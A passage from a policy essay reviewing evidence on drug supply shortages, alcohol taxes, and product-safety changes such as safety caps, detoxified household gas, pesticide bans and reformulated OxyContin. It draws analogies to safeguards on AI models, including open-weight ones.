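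### The Soviet campaign and South Africa's pandemic bans

In 1985 the Soviet government cut the output of its distilleries, raised prices and shortened the hours when shops could sell alcohol. It owned the legal producers, so it could reduce the legal supply by ordering them to make less. Drinking fell considerably, and the campaign is estimated to have prevented thousands of deaths (Neufeld, Bobrova and colleagues, 2020, *Alcohol control policies in Former Soviet Union countries*). The government later abandoned the campaign, and the state monopoly broke up. Drinking then increased, and deaths rose steeply in many former Soviet countries.

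The rise in deaths seems to confirm that the campaign had worked, but mass unemployment, failing health services and severe stress in those years could also have contributed. Belarus, which kept its state monopoly on alcohol production, is the only Eastern European country in the group where deaths didn't peak sharply in the 1990s, although they rose slowly until the mid-2000s. Moldova also kept a production monopoly, but deaths there still peaked. Control over producers may have helped Belarus, but it can't have been enough on its own.

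South Africa banned sales of alcohol and of cigarettes for parts of 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Injury deaths fell during the alcohol bans, but curfews and travel limits were also keeping people off the roads and out of bars, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the bans' effect. The cigarette ban provides more direct evidence of substitution, because many smokers kept buying from illegal sellers at much higher prices.

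### Raising the price of alcohol

A tax is a partial supply control because it raises a product's price without taking it off the market. Studies reviewed in *The Effects of Prices on Alcohol Use and its Consequences* (Xu and Chaloupka, 2011) suggest that a 10% rise in alcohol prices cuts cirrhosis deaths by 8.3 to 12.8% in the long run. If so, a price rise of 10 to 20% would prevent about the same share of cirrhosis deaths as Dills and Miron attribute to constitutional Prohibition, without driving people to drink industrial alcohol.

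The estimate is hard to reconcile with the evidence on heavy drinkers, who suffer most of the cirrhosis. Across 112 studies of drinkers in general, a 10% price rise reduced beer consumption by an average of 4.6%, wine by 6.9% and spirits by 8%. In ten studies of alcohol abuse, the average reduction was only 2.8%, which seems too small to cut cirrhosis deaths by a tenth. Time may explain part of the gap, because people who drink less this year have a weaker habit next year, and responses to price are generally larger in the long run.

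Actual tax changes provide better evidence. When Finland cut its alcohol taxes, deaths from cirrhosis rose sharply and at once. When Alaska raised its taxes, deaths from alcohol-related disease fell immediately and stayed lower. A long-term trend could explain either result alone, but it is less likely to explain both. But Xu and Chaloupka caution that researchers have not directly demonstrated that price changes cause the changes in harm, and one study they cite found no significant effect of beer prices on cirrhosis.

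The top fifth of American drinkers consume about 85% of the alcohol, so the people who respond least to price account for most of the harm. Teenagers and young adults respond to price more than the general population does. A moderate obstacle therefore does most to discourage people who haven't yet formed a habit.

### Methamphetamine in 1995

Methamphetamine requires chemicals that few traffickers can produce, whereas people can make alcohol from sugar and yeast. In the early 1990s the big traffickers relied on ephedrine, a legally manufactured ingredient of cold medicines. Over 18 months ending in 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and foreign officials blocked or seized about 200 tons of ephedrine bound for the cartels, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*.

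Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed when the government disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine in mid-1995. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people arrested by 55%.

This evidence is unusually strong for a before-and-after comparison. Fewer arrests might only mean that police priorities had changed, but that can't easily explain why hospitals also admitted fewer patients while the price tripled. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially.

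They also found that most of the effect soon wore off. After four months methamphetamine cost no more than it had before the shortage. Within 18 months its purity had nearly recovered, and about as many users as before were being arrested or admitted to hospitals and treatment. Traffickers had switched to substitute chemicals and diverted shipments from other distributors.

States later limited sales of the cold medicines that small producers were buying from pharmacies to make methamphetamine. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) compared states that had passed such a law with those that hadn't yet, and found that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Closing home laboratories protects the people who live there from explosions and poisoning, but it does little to reduce drug use if large producers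 replace the lost supply.

The long-run record suggests that methamphetamine suppliers recovered from the shortage of 1995. The drug market researcher Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, cites an average purity of 91.3% among street-level dealers, about the same as before the shortage. In recent police data, a gram cost about $46, roughly half the price of a gram of cocaine.

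### The Australian heroin shortage

Australia's heroin supply shrank abruptly around the end of 2000, after a major supply route closed. Opioid overdose deaths fell by 60%, according to *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026). The size and speed of this fall make it one of the clearest examples of a shortage saving lives. But it is one event in one country, and a count of opioid deaths doesn't include harm from the drugs people took instead.

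When heroin became scarce in Australia, some users turned to methamphetamine. Peter Reuter, a drug policy researcher at the University of Maryland, told Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction, that a fair reading of the research would show substantial benefits from the shortage, even though methamphetamine use rose at first. Filter's article, *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, argues that new harms usually cancel out or outweigh such benefits in the long run. Whether they did in Australia depends on how many deaths and injuries the extra methamphetamine caused. Since an overdose of heroin is much more likely to kill than a dose of methamphetamine, the switch could have saved lives even if just as many people went on using drugs.

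### The fentanyl shortage

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a typical counterfeit pill contains about two milligrams. Dealers could once order it almost pure from China. China restricted fentanyl-related drugs during the first Trump administration, and Mexican criminal groups began making fentanyl from Chinese chemicals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). The restriction moved production to Mexico but did not cut off the supply of ingredients.

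American deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024, the annual rate had dropped by more than a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) proposed that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade, possibly tied to Chinese government actions, had sharply reduced deaths in the United States and Canada.

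Petrova describes several kinds of evidence for their argument. Dealers who run short of a drug often dilute it instead of raising the price, and the average purity of fentanyl powder that police seized fell from about 25% in 2023 to about 11% by the end of 2024. The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Complaints on Reddit about a fentanyl "drought" multiplied from July 2023. Moderators banned such posts for a time, and the complaints surged again when they lifted the ban.

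Comparing Canada with the United States helps explain why opioid deaths fell. Mexican groups smuggle finished fentanyl into the United States, whereas Canadian traffickers mostly make their own, and both depend on chemicals from China. A crackdown at the Mexican border or a war between cartels should have left Canada largely unaffected. Yet opioid deaths there began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, at about the same time as in the United States, although the two countries have very different drug policies.

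China did act against the trade. Its embassy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the government had shut down 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements between October 2023 and August 2025. But China and the United States announced their joint crackdown in November 2023, months after American deaths had started to fall. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the study, suspects that China began earlier without announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this, because relations were still tense and Beijing would have wanted to publicize its enforcement.

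Timing is also a problem for the shortage explanation within the United States. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that overdose death rates peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 more in 2021 and in another 20 before mid-2023. A shortage that began in mid-2023 cannot have started the decline in those 45 states. It could have accelerated the decline, and deaths did fall fastest in 2024 in every region.

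Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested region by region whether purity drives deaths. If it does, deaths should rise when purity rises and fall when it falls. They compared the months when purity rose from 12.8% to 25.8% with the months when it fell back to 11.2%.

| Region | Change in fentanyl death rate while purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change while purity more than halved (October 2023 to September 2024) |
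|---|---|---|
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths rose with purity only in the West. In the Midwest, deaths fell by almost half while the drug's purity supposedly doubled.

Purity and deaths later fell together, but so did many other things. Vangelov and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.37 between them, on a scale where 1 means that two series move in perfect step and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Dasgupta and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.63, between overdose deaths and consumer price inflation, which does not cause overdoses. Inflation also rose and fell around the pandemic, and any two series with that shape will correlate. After Dasgupta and colleagues filtered out such shared movements, purity explained almost none of the monthly changes in deaths in the Midwest, Northeast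 and South during the period when purity was rising. When purity was falling, there was a modest link in the Midwest and Northeast.

The purity figures may be misleading. In 2023 the DEA told its laboratories to concentrate on seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than the bags sold on the street. This change in sampling may explain part of the 2023 peak in purity and part of the fall that followed.

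This weakens the original evidence more than it weakens the theory. Dasgupta and colleagues had only 15 months of rising purity and 12 of falling purity, and they had to apply one national figure to every region, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Better local data from British Columbia, where services test drugs that users bring in, do show one. Each extra percentage point of fentanyl there went with 0.072 more deaths per 100,000 people, though the link was strong in some districts and absent in others. Toronto fits the theory less well, because opioid deaths there peaked around the start of 2021, while purity stayed high until early 2024.

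*Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* (Dahlen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the decline in deaths supply explains. It compared states over time and found that when fentanyl's share of drug seizures fell by one percentage point, a state had 0.018 fewer opioid deaths per 100,000 people a month. Nationally, the share fell by 5.6 points, which corresponds to about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2% of the decline. But the measure counts a seizure as fentanyl whatever its strength, so the share would not have changed if every dealer had halved the fentanyl in each bag. The 9.2% therefore leaves out dilution, the main effect Vangelov and colleagues describe.

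Urine tests measure the drugs people took, so they don't depend on what the police choose to seize. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) includes urine tests from patients in treatment for drug problems. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations fell by 64.8% in the South, 38.1% in the Northeast and 33.6% in the Midwest. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports a similar fall among patients in Chicago. A shortage could explain these results, but so could people choosing to take less.

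There are good reasons to think that many did. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of Americans addicted to opioids fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, years before any shortage, as doctors prescribed fewer opioid painkillers. A model published in 2022 had predicted that opioid deaths would decline after peaking in 2023. Other researchers point to the end of the pandemic, wider use of treatment and of the overdose antidote naloxone, or the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died.

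Most plausibly, the decline had several causes, and a shortage added to it from the second half of 2023. No available study can establish how much it added. Vangelov and colleagues don't claim that supply explains the whole decline, and Dasgupta and colleagues accept that purity may have fallen in particular places, saving lives there.

By April 2026, annual overdose deaths from all drugs had fallen by 40.5% from their peak, to about 67,000. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports that deaths fell by 12% nationally in the year to March 2026 but rose in 430 counties. If there was a shortage in the West, it has ended. The fentanyl concentrations that Tanz and colleagues measured there fell by 59.3% between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268.4% over the next two years, to about 50% above their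 level at the start of 2023.

### Do bans make drugs stronger?

Critics of drug enforcement often cite an "iron law of prohibition", which holds that stricter enforcement pushes a market towards stronger products because they pack more of the drug into the same space. A van carrying 1,000 litres of beer at 5% holds 50 litres of pure alcohol, while the same volume of spirits at 40% holds 400 litres, for much the same risk of arrest. Fentanyl is an extreme case, since Caulkins calculates that one ounce of nearly pure powder is enough for more than 14,000 pills.

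The methamphetamine and fentanyl shortages had the opposite effect, at least at first. Methamphetamine purity fell from 90% to 20%, and fentanyl powder apparently lost more than half its strength. Sellers concentrate a product when the main difficulty is getting it past the police, and dilute it when they can't get enough of the drug. Controlling a drug's ingredients should therefore weaken it until sellers find a replacement.

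Methamphetamine also offers little support for the iron law in the long run, because it is about as pure today as it was before 1995. American sentencing rules give dealers a reason to dilute it, since the amount that triggers a given sentence is ten times as large for a diluted mixture as for the pure drug. Caulkins nevertheless finds that dilution is uncommon.

The evidence supports the claim more strongly when sellers can switch to a different drug. Fentanyl replaced heroin across the United States from east to west, and deaths accelerated as it spread. According to a Cato Institute commentary, producers who can't get fentanyl's ingredients may move on to nitazenes, synthetic opioids that require different chemicals and already appear more often in toxicology reports. But enforcement isn't the only possible reason for such changes. Fentanyl needs no poppy fields and costs little to make,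 so traffickers would have had a motive to switch even without new enforcement.

It is just as hard to say what caused the West's recent trouble. Among fentanyl deaths there, the share with evidence of powder rose by 73.6% between early 2023 and late 2025, while the share with evidence of counterfeit pills fell by 72.4%. Powder is generally stronger, but it was already more common than pills in deaths in the other three regions, so the West may just have caught up with them. Some critics also cite the people who moved to heroin after the maker of OxyContin reformulated its pills, but that was a change in product design rather than a ban.

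These cases support a narrower claim than the iron law. Cutting off one drug can lead sellers to switch to a more dangerous one if it is easier to make or smuggle. The poisonous alcohol of the 1920s points to a different danger, that buyers can't tell what is in an illegal product, whether it is strong or weak.

### Bottlenecks and how long they held

The cuts differed in what sellers had to replace before they could return to business.

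| Case | Size of the effect | How long it lasted | What sellers had to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Prohibition, 1920–33 | Drinking down by about 70% at first; cirrhosis deaths down 10–20% | Drinking recovered to 60–70% of its old level within several years | Legal breweries and distilleries |
| Soviet campaign, 1985 | Considerable fall in drinking; thousands of deaths prevented | Drinking rose again after the campaign ended | Output from state producers |
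| US methamphetamine, 1995 | Hospital admissions down 50% | Price recovered in 4 months, most other measures within about 18 | Ephedrine |
| Australian heroin, from about 2000 | Opioid overdose deaths down 60% | Long-term balance disputed | A major import route |
| North American fentanyl, from 2023 | US overdose deaths down 40.5% by April 2026, partly for other reasons | Urine concentrations have rebounded in the West but remain lower elsewhere | Chemicals from China |

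Alcohol was the hardest of these substances to restrict at a single point in its supply. Closing the legal breweries removed the most convenient source, but thousands of people could set up small stills, and the police had to find them one at a time. Methamphetamine producers all needed the same few chemicals. Officials could block those chemicals and reduce the output of laboratories they had never located, which explains how one operation briefly halved methamphetamine-related hospital admissions across a whole market.

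Traffickers can also get around a bottleneck of this kind quickly, because they need only one new supplier or recipe. Felony arrests and treatment admissions rose again after 1995 even though the original ephedrine shipments never arrived. According to Driscoll (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, the fentanyl disruption has already lasted longer than experts expected, but traffickers still have access to other chemicals and methods, and few countries can enforce such controls on a large scale. An employee of a chemical company in Hubei, China, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that selling controlled chemicals abroad was still "not much trouble".

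Even a temporary shortage can save many lives, and it gives governments time to prepare for the drug's return. Vangelov and colleagues advise policymakers to expand treatment and prevention while fentanyl is scarce, because demand for it remains. Toner uses the same reasoning to argue for using the adaptation buffer. However, health officials don't know when a drug shortage will end, whereas AI developers can often see a dangerous capability in their own models before it becomes widely available.

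## Making a dangerous product safer or removing its worst version

Traffickers who lost one source of a banned drug could usually find another, because their customers still wanted it. Governments and manufacturers have also tried keeping a product on sale but making it less dangerous, or withdrawing only its most dangerous version. Most buyers can then keep using the product much as before, so illegal sellers have little to offer them. This approach has saved many lives, but in the best-studied failure people switched to something deadlier.

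### Safety caps on medicine bottles

Under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires child-resistant packaging for about 30 categories of medicines and household products. Poisoning by these products killed 216 children under five in 1972 and about 24 a year between 2016 and 2018, according to CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018*.

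The 89% fall can't all be due to packaging, since medical care also improved over those 45 years. In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, Rodgers (1996) calculated the death rate among under-fives who swallowed prescription drugs for each year from 1964 to 1992, and used a regression model to isolate the effect of the packaging from 1974 onwards. Rodgers estimated that the packaging reduced the rate by up to 45% from the level projected without it. Since the rule applied nationwide, this estimate depends on how well the model projected the earlier trend.

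Toddlers who can't open a medicine bottle don't look for a stronger poison or learn from others how to remove the cap, and the cap only has to hold until an adult comes back. Families also finish their medicines or throw them away, so new packaging gradually replaces the old without anyone having to collect it.

### Household gas in Britain

In the early 1960s, British homes used coal gas, which contained a lethal amount of carbon monoxide. Gas poisoning accounted for more than two in five suicides in England and Wales. Over the following years, suppliers removed the carbon monoxide and then switched to natural gas.

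*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell markedly in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. Kreitman thought that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced such a change. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of this and similar measures in 26 countries. In England and Wales, gas suicides fell by 85% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and suicides by all methods fell by 33%. In Birmingham, gas suicides fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970.

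Many people evidently did not turn to another method. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that a suicidal crisis is usually short and that people often prefer a particular method. If that method is unavailable, the crisis may pass before they find another, and if they use a less lethal one, they are more likely to survive.

Researchers disagree about how many people switched to other methods. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* states that the British decline happened without a compensating rise in other methods. Kreitman's own analysis contradicts this, because it found that suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups. The table uses rates that Lim and colleagues collected, and its last column is the total rate minus the rate for the targeted method.

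| Change | Suicides by the targeted method, per 100,000 people | All suicides | All other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household gas, Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 4.21 → 0.21 | 9.10 → 8.16 | 4.89 → 7.95 |
| Household gas, Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | 1.40 → 0.04 | 6.56 → 8.62 | 5.16 → 8.58 |
| Catalytic converters in cars, England and Wales, 1992 to 1998 | 2.54 → 1.06 | 10.69 → 9.83 | 8.15 → 8.77 |
| Pesticide bans, Sri Lanka, 2011 to 2015 | 8.5 → 4.2 | 18.3 → 14.3 | 9.8 → 10.1 |
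| Pesticide ban, South Korea, 2011 to 2013 | 5.26 → 2.67 | 34.9 → 30.26 | 29.64 → 27.59 |

Suicides by other methods can rise for reasons other than people switching from gas. In the Netherlands they rose by 3.4 per 100,000, while gas suicides fell by only 1.4. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched, more than half of the rise would have had a different cause. In Scotland the rise in other methods was about three-quarters as large as the fall in gas suicides, which looks like heavy switching but may also have another explanation.

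Unemployment may have been one such cause in Britain. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by methods other than gas from 1955 to 1980. The total suicide rate fell between 1962 and 1971 although unemployment was rising, contrary to earlier British experience. If unemployment was pushing suicides up, the change of gas saved more lives than the fall in the total suggests. But a shared upward trend could produce much of that correlation, and the correlation was lower, at 0.70, from 1964 to 1974.

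Total suicides have also tended to rise when a new method spread, which would not happen if the new method only replaced old ones. *Suicide epidemics* examined three such periods in England and Wales and in Taiwan, and found that the total rose in five of six series, counting men and women separately. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, gas suicides rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000, while other suicides fell only from 21.0 to 20.1. This limited substitution when gas arrived makes it more plausible that substitution was also limited when gas became safe.

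### The most toxic pesticides

Sri Lanka banned or restricted its most toxic pesticides in stages from 1984. These were supply controls, but farmers could still buy other pesticides, so the controls worked much like a product design mandate.

Sri Lanka's suicide rate fell from 52.9 per 100,000 in 1995 to 23.5 in 2005, according to one study in Lim and colleagues' review. Another study reports that pesticide suicides fell from 10.1 per 100,000 in 1996 to 4.5 in 2009. The drop in the overall rate is about five times as large as the drop in the pesticide rate, so fewer pesticide suicides can't explain all of it if both sets of figures are right. A third study gives a pesticide suicide rate of 8.5 per 100,000 in 2011, which suggests researchers counted these deaths in different ways.

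A later round of bans, between 2008 and 2011, provides clearer evidence because one study tracked both the pesticide suicide rate and the overall suicide rate. Over four years the pesticide rate fell by 4.3 per 100,000 and the overall rate fell by 4.0, so switching to other methods offset very little of the benefit. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* likewise found that suicides by hanging increased somewhat, but by much less than self-poisoning deaths fell.

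*An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides* notes that suicides in Western Samoa rose after the weedkiller paraquat arrived and fell after the government banned it, but suicide attempts did not follow the same pattern. The ban seems to have made attempts less deadly but not less common. Some people probably survived because they switched to something less toxic.

Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues (2008) compared Sri Lankan crop yields before and after the pesticide bans of the 1990s and found no sign that these life-saving bans had reduced harvests. Other pesticides did the same job, so farmers had little reason to look for smuggled supplies of the banned ones.

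Licensing buyers worked less well than banning the product. Britain required an occupational licence to buy concentrated paraquat from 1972, but paraquat suicides rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland introduced a similar rule in 1975, and cases rose from seven in 1974 to 13 in 1976. These numbers are small, and deaths might have risen even faster without the licences. But a licence controls only the purchase, and after a farmer buys the product legally, others in the household can still get hold of it.

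Bans didn't always reduce total suicides either. In India, the pesticide suicide rate roughly halved between 2001 and 2014, while suicides by hanging increased rapidly. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reviews of research on limiting access to suicide methods and rated 12 of them critically low in quality. The evidence on pesticides was among the better evidence they examined. In a review they rated highly, the stronger studies found that after bans, pesticide suicides fell by 28 to 61% and suicides overall by 7 to 45%.

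### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In 1998 Britain limited packs of the painkiller paracetamol to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops, without changing the drug itself. Annual paracetamol suicides in England and Wales fell from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009. Hawton and colleagues (2013) estimated a 43% reduction using an interrupted time series.

The size of the effect is still in dispute. Steeg and colleagues describe an earlier review in which five of six studies found that hospital admissions for paracetamol poisoning fell by 11 to 31%, but the evidence on deaths was mixed. Those studies followed patients for only a year or two, so they could have missed a gradual effect. But Lim and colleagues note that deaths from other medicines and poisons also fell after 1998, which suggests that something besides smaller paracetamol packs was also reducing poisoning deaths.

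Britain got a clearer result when it withdrew co-proxamol, a painkiller that combined paracetamol with a more dangerous drug, between 2005 and 2007. Suicides involving co-proxamol were 61% lower in 2005–2010 than in 1998–2004, and suicides by other methods also fell slightly. Patients could use other painkillers, and people in crisis no longer had co-proxamol at home.

### The crush-resistant OxyContin pill

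OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, sold in pills that release the drug over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pills and replaced them with a version that was hard to crush. Patients who took the pills as directed got the same pain relief, and the price didn't change.

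The old pills disappeared quickly, making up 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011 and 0.6% by that December, according to Alpert, Powell and Pacula, in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But over the same years heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000, after staying fairly constant for a decade.

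Since the new pill replaced the old one everywhere at once, Alpert and colleagues couldn't compare states that had it with states that didn't. Instead they used differences in how much the change should have mattered. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common. In simplified form, their model is:

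Heroin deaths per 100,000 = the state's usual level + the national change that year + (effect in that year × the state's earlier OxyContin misuse rate)

The effect was close to zero in every year before the new pill arrived, so heroin deaths had followed similar trends in states with high and low misuse, as difference-in-differences requires. Afterwards the effect rose sharply and kept growing. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. By that estimate, the new pill raised heroin deaths by about two per 100,000 more in Rhode Island than in Illinois. The estimate rose from 2.2 to 3.6 when Alpert and colleagues also controlled for painkiller misuse in general, so policies aimed at all painkillers are an unlikely explanation.

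Alpert and colleagues calculated that the new pill might explain as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This estimate is less certain than their comparison of how much deaths rose in states with high and low OxyContin misuse, because it also assumes that the same relationship would hold in a state with no misuse. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths, because the changes in heroin deaths and in deaths from other opioids largely offset each other.

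Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths. The best fit for prescriptions was August 2010, the month OxyContin was reformulated, and the best fit for heroin deaths was September 2010. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downturn in the same quarter.

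Evans and colleagues also divided states by their earlier oxycodone use and their earlier heroin death rate, a rough measure of how easily people could buy heroin. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states where both were high. The combined death rate from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change in states with high oxycodone use but less heroin, but not in states with plenty of both. The new pill therefore seems to have done some good where heroin, its closest illegal substitute, was harder to find. Nationally, they concluded that a heroin death had replaced every opioid death the new pill prevented, although their data could not rule out a modest net change in either direction.

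Other researchers doubt that the new pill caused the switch to heroin. In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) used court-released records of every pain pill sold in America to separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone, which remained easy to crush. OxyContin made up only 3% of oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or around 20% after adjusting for strength. They estimate that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in cities where OxyContin misuse had been common.

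Zhang and Guth found that heroin deaths later rose in places with high exposure to generic oxycodone, not in places with high exposure to OxyContin, and that the rise was not statistically significant until 2012. When they left generic oxycodone out of their model, their result matched that of Alpert and colleagues. This suggests that the earlier study may have attributed to OxyContin an effect of oxycodone in general. But whether users moved to heroin or to generic pills, the new pill was not a success, because both studies found that overdose deaths did not fall.

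A decline in the supply of prescription opioids is another possible explanation for the shift from prescription to illegal opioid deaths. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied 9,419 opioid overdose deaths in West Virginia between 2005 and 2020. Shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets to the state peaked in the third quarter of 2011, a year after OxyContin changed. A time-series model with its turning point at this peak fitted the shift in deaths better than one with its turning point at the OxyContin change. But when they measured shipments by strength rather than number of tablets, the peak came in late 2012 and the shipment model fitted worse than the OxyContin one. Because it covers only one state and the two events were so close together, the study can't rule out that both contributed.

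The longer-run findings on reformulated OxyContin are worse. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, compared states with high and low earlier misuse over more years and concluded that the reformulation had stimulated illegal drug markets to grow and evolve. Dealers in a market that had expanded to serve former OxyContin users could later sell fentanyl to them and to others. This explanation is plausible but harder to test, because over a longer period other differences between states, such as when fentanyl arrived, could also have affected overdoses.

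Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, used the same comparison and found that drug arrests and car thefts rose more in states that had more misuse before the reformulation. The car theft result could be due to chance, because they also examined several other outcomes, including burglary and food pantry use.

### Safer cars and careless drivers

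The OxyContin result reminded Evans and colleagues of economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument about cars. American regulators began requiring seat belts and other safety features in new cars in the 1960s. Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer would take more risks, which economists call risk compensation, and concluded that the standards had not reduced road deaths. Risk compensation also shifts harm to other people, such as pedestrians, whom a driver's seat belt doesn't protect.

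Suppose 100 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die in crashes each year, and new safety features cut the risk of dying in a crash by 30% for people in cars. If people drive as before, total deaths fall from 120 to 90. If they crash 10% more often, total deaths still fall to 99, although pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 22. Drivers would have to crash a third more often to cancel the benefit and bring the total back to 120.

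Later data don't support compensation on that scale. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Better roads, better emergency care and less drunk driving account for some of this, so the trend alone isn't conclusive. Cohen and Einav (2003) tested Peltzman's idea more directly by studying seat belt use as American states made belts compulsory. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and no significant evidence that people who wore them drove more carelessly.

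Drivers and people who crush pills respond differently to safer products because they want different things from them. Most drivers want to get somewhere, and the danger is a side effect they are glad to lose. People who crushed OxyContin wanted the drug's rapid release, which the new pill took away.

### Accidental, impulsive and determined users

A small obstacle can protect accidental users completely, because they never wanted the harmful result. It can also protect many impulsive users, whose wish to do harm may pass before they find another way. Determined users, including people with an addiction, will spend time and money to get around the obstacle. Most products have all three kinds of users, so the same change can protect some people but not others.

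Few people misuse AI by accident, the way a toddler swallows pills. Fraud and making a fake nude of a classmate both require intent. A safety cap resembles a default setting, such as one that makes an image generator produce clothed figures unless the user asks for something else. This keeps users from getting nude images they didn't ask for, but it doesn't stop anyone who wants them.

Impulsive misuse is probably more common. A pupil who tries to undress someone in a photo with a popular app and is refused may not look for another app, much as people in a suicidal crisis often did not seek another method once their kitchen gas was no longer lethal. But a suicidal crisis usually passes quickly, whereas a grudge against a classmate or a wish to impress friends can last for weeks. The pupil also needs only one friend who knows of another app to get around the refusal.

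People who run scams for a living resemble the determined users who crushed OxyContin. They have a steady reason to look for alternatives, and once they find one, they can use it for many crimes. Making one popular chatbot safer should therefore do little to stop them if an unrestricted model of similar ability is available.

How closely a substitute matches the original matters as much as the person's motive. Nothing in most British homes was as familiar, available and lethal as coal gas. OxyContin users could get crushable generic pills, and in many places heroin. Switching to heroin meant dealing with illegal sellers and a drug of unknown strength, which probably deterred some of them. Someone who doesn't like the new version of an open-weight model has a closer substitute than any drug user had, because they can keep using the old version, which is free and familiar and does exactly what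 it did before.

That advantage shrinks as newer models improve. If only the safer models can clone a voice convincingly or find a difficult software flaw, a person who keeps using an old copy goes without those abilities. A product design mandate for open-weight models should therefore work better on abilities that no public model has yet, for as long as the new models' safeguards or filtered training data hold up. It can do almost nothing about what people can already do with files they have downloaded.

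Farmers gave up the most toxic pesticides because other products protected their crops. Most people who edit photos would likewise lose nothing if their software could no longer make fake nude images of strangers. When a safer version serves honest users equally well, they have no reason to keep using or sharing the unsafe one, so it has fewer customers. But an unsafe AI model can stay available without customers because a volunteer can host the file for free, whereas a pesticide factory needs customers to keep running.

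### Old copies that never wear out

All the physical products in these studies were used up or wore out, though at very different speeds. The change in household gas reached every home on a supplier's network, whether or not the residents wanted it. Patients used up the old OxyContin pills within about a year. Cars took much longer to wear out. Lim and colleagues cite an American study in which suicides using car exhaust fell as ownership of older, more polluting vehicles fell, so a rule for new cars took many years to have its full effect.

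If owners scrapped a hypothetical 7% of the remaining old cars each year, 48% would still be on the road after ten years and 11% after 30. A model's weights don't decay. People stop using old models when they prefer newer ones or can no longer run the software that supports them, but misusers who need an old model for its lack of safeguards have a reason to keep it working.

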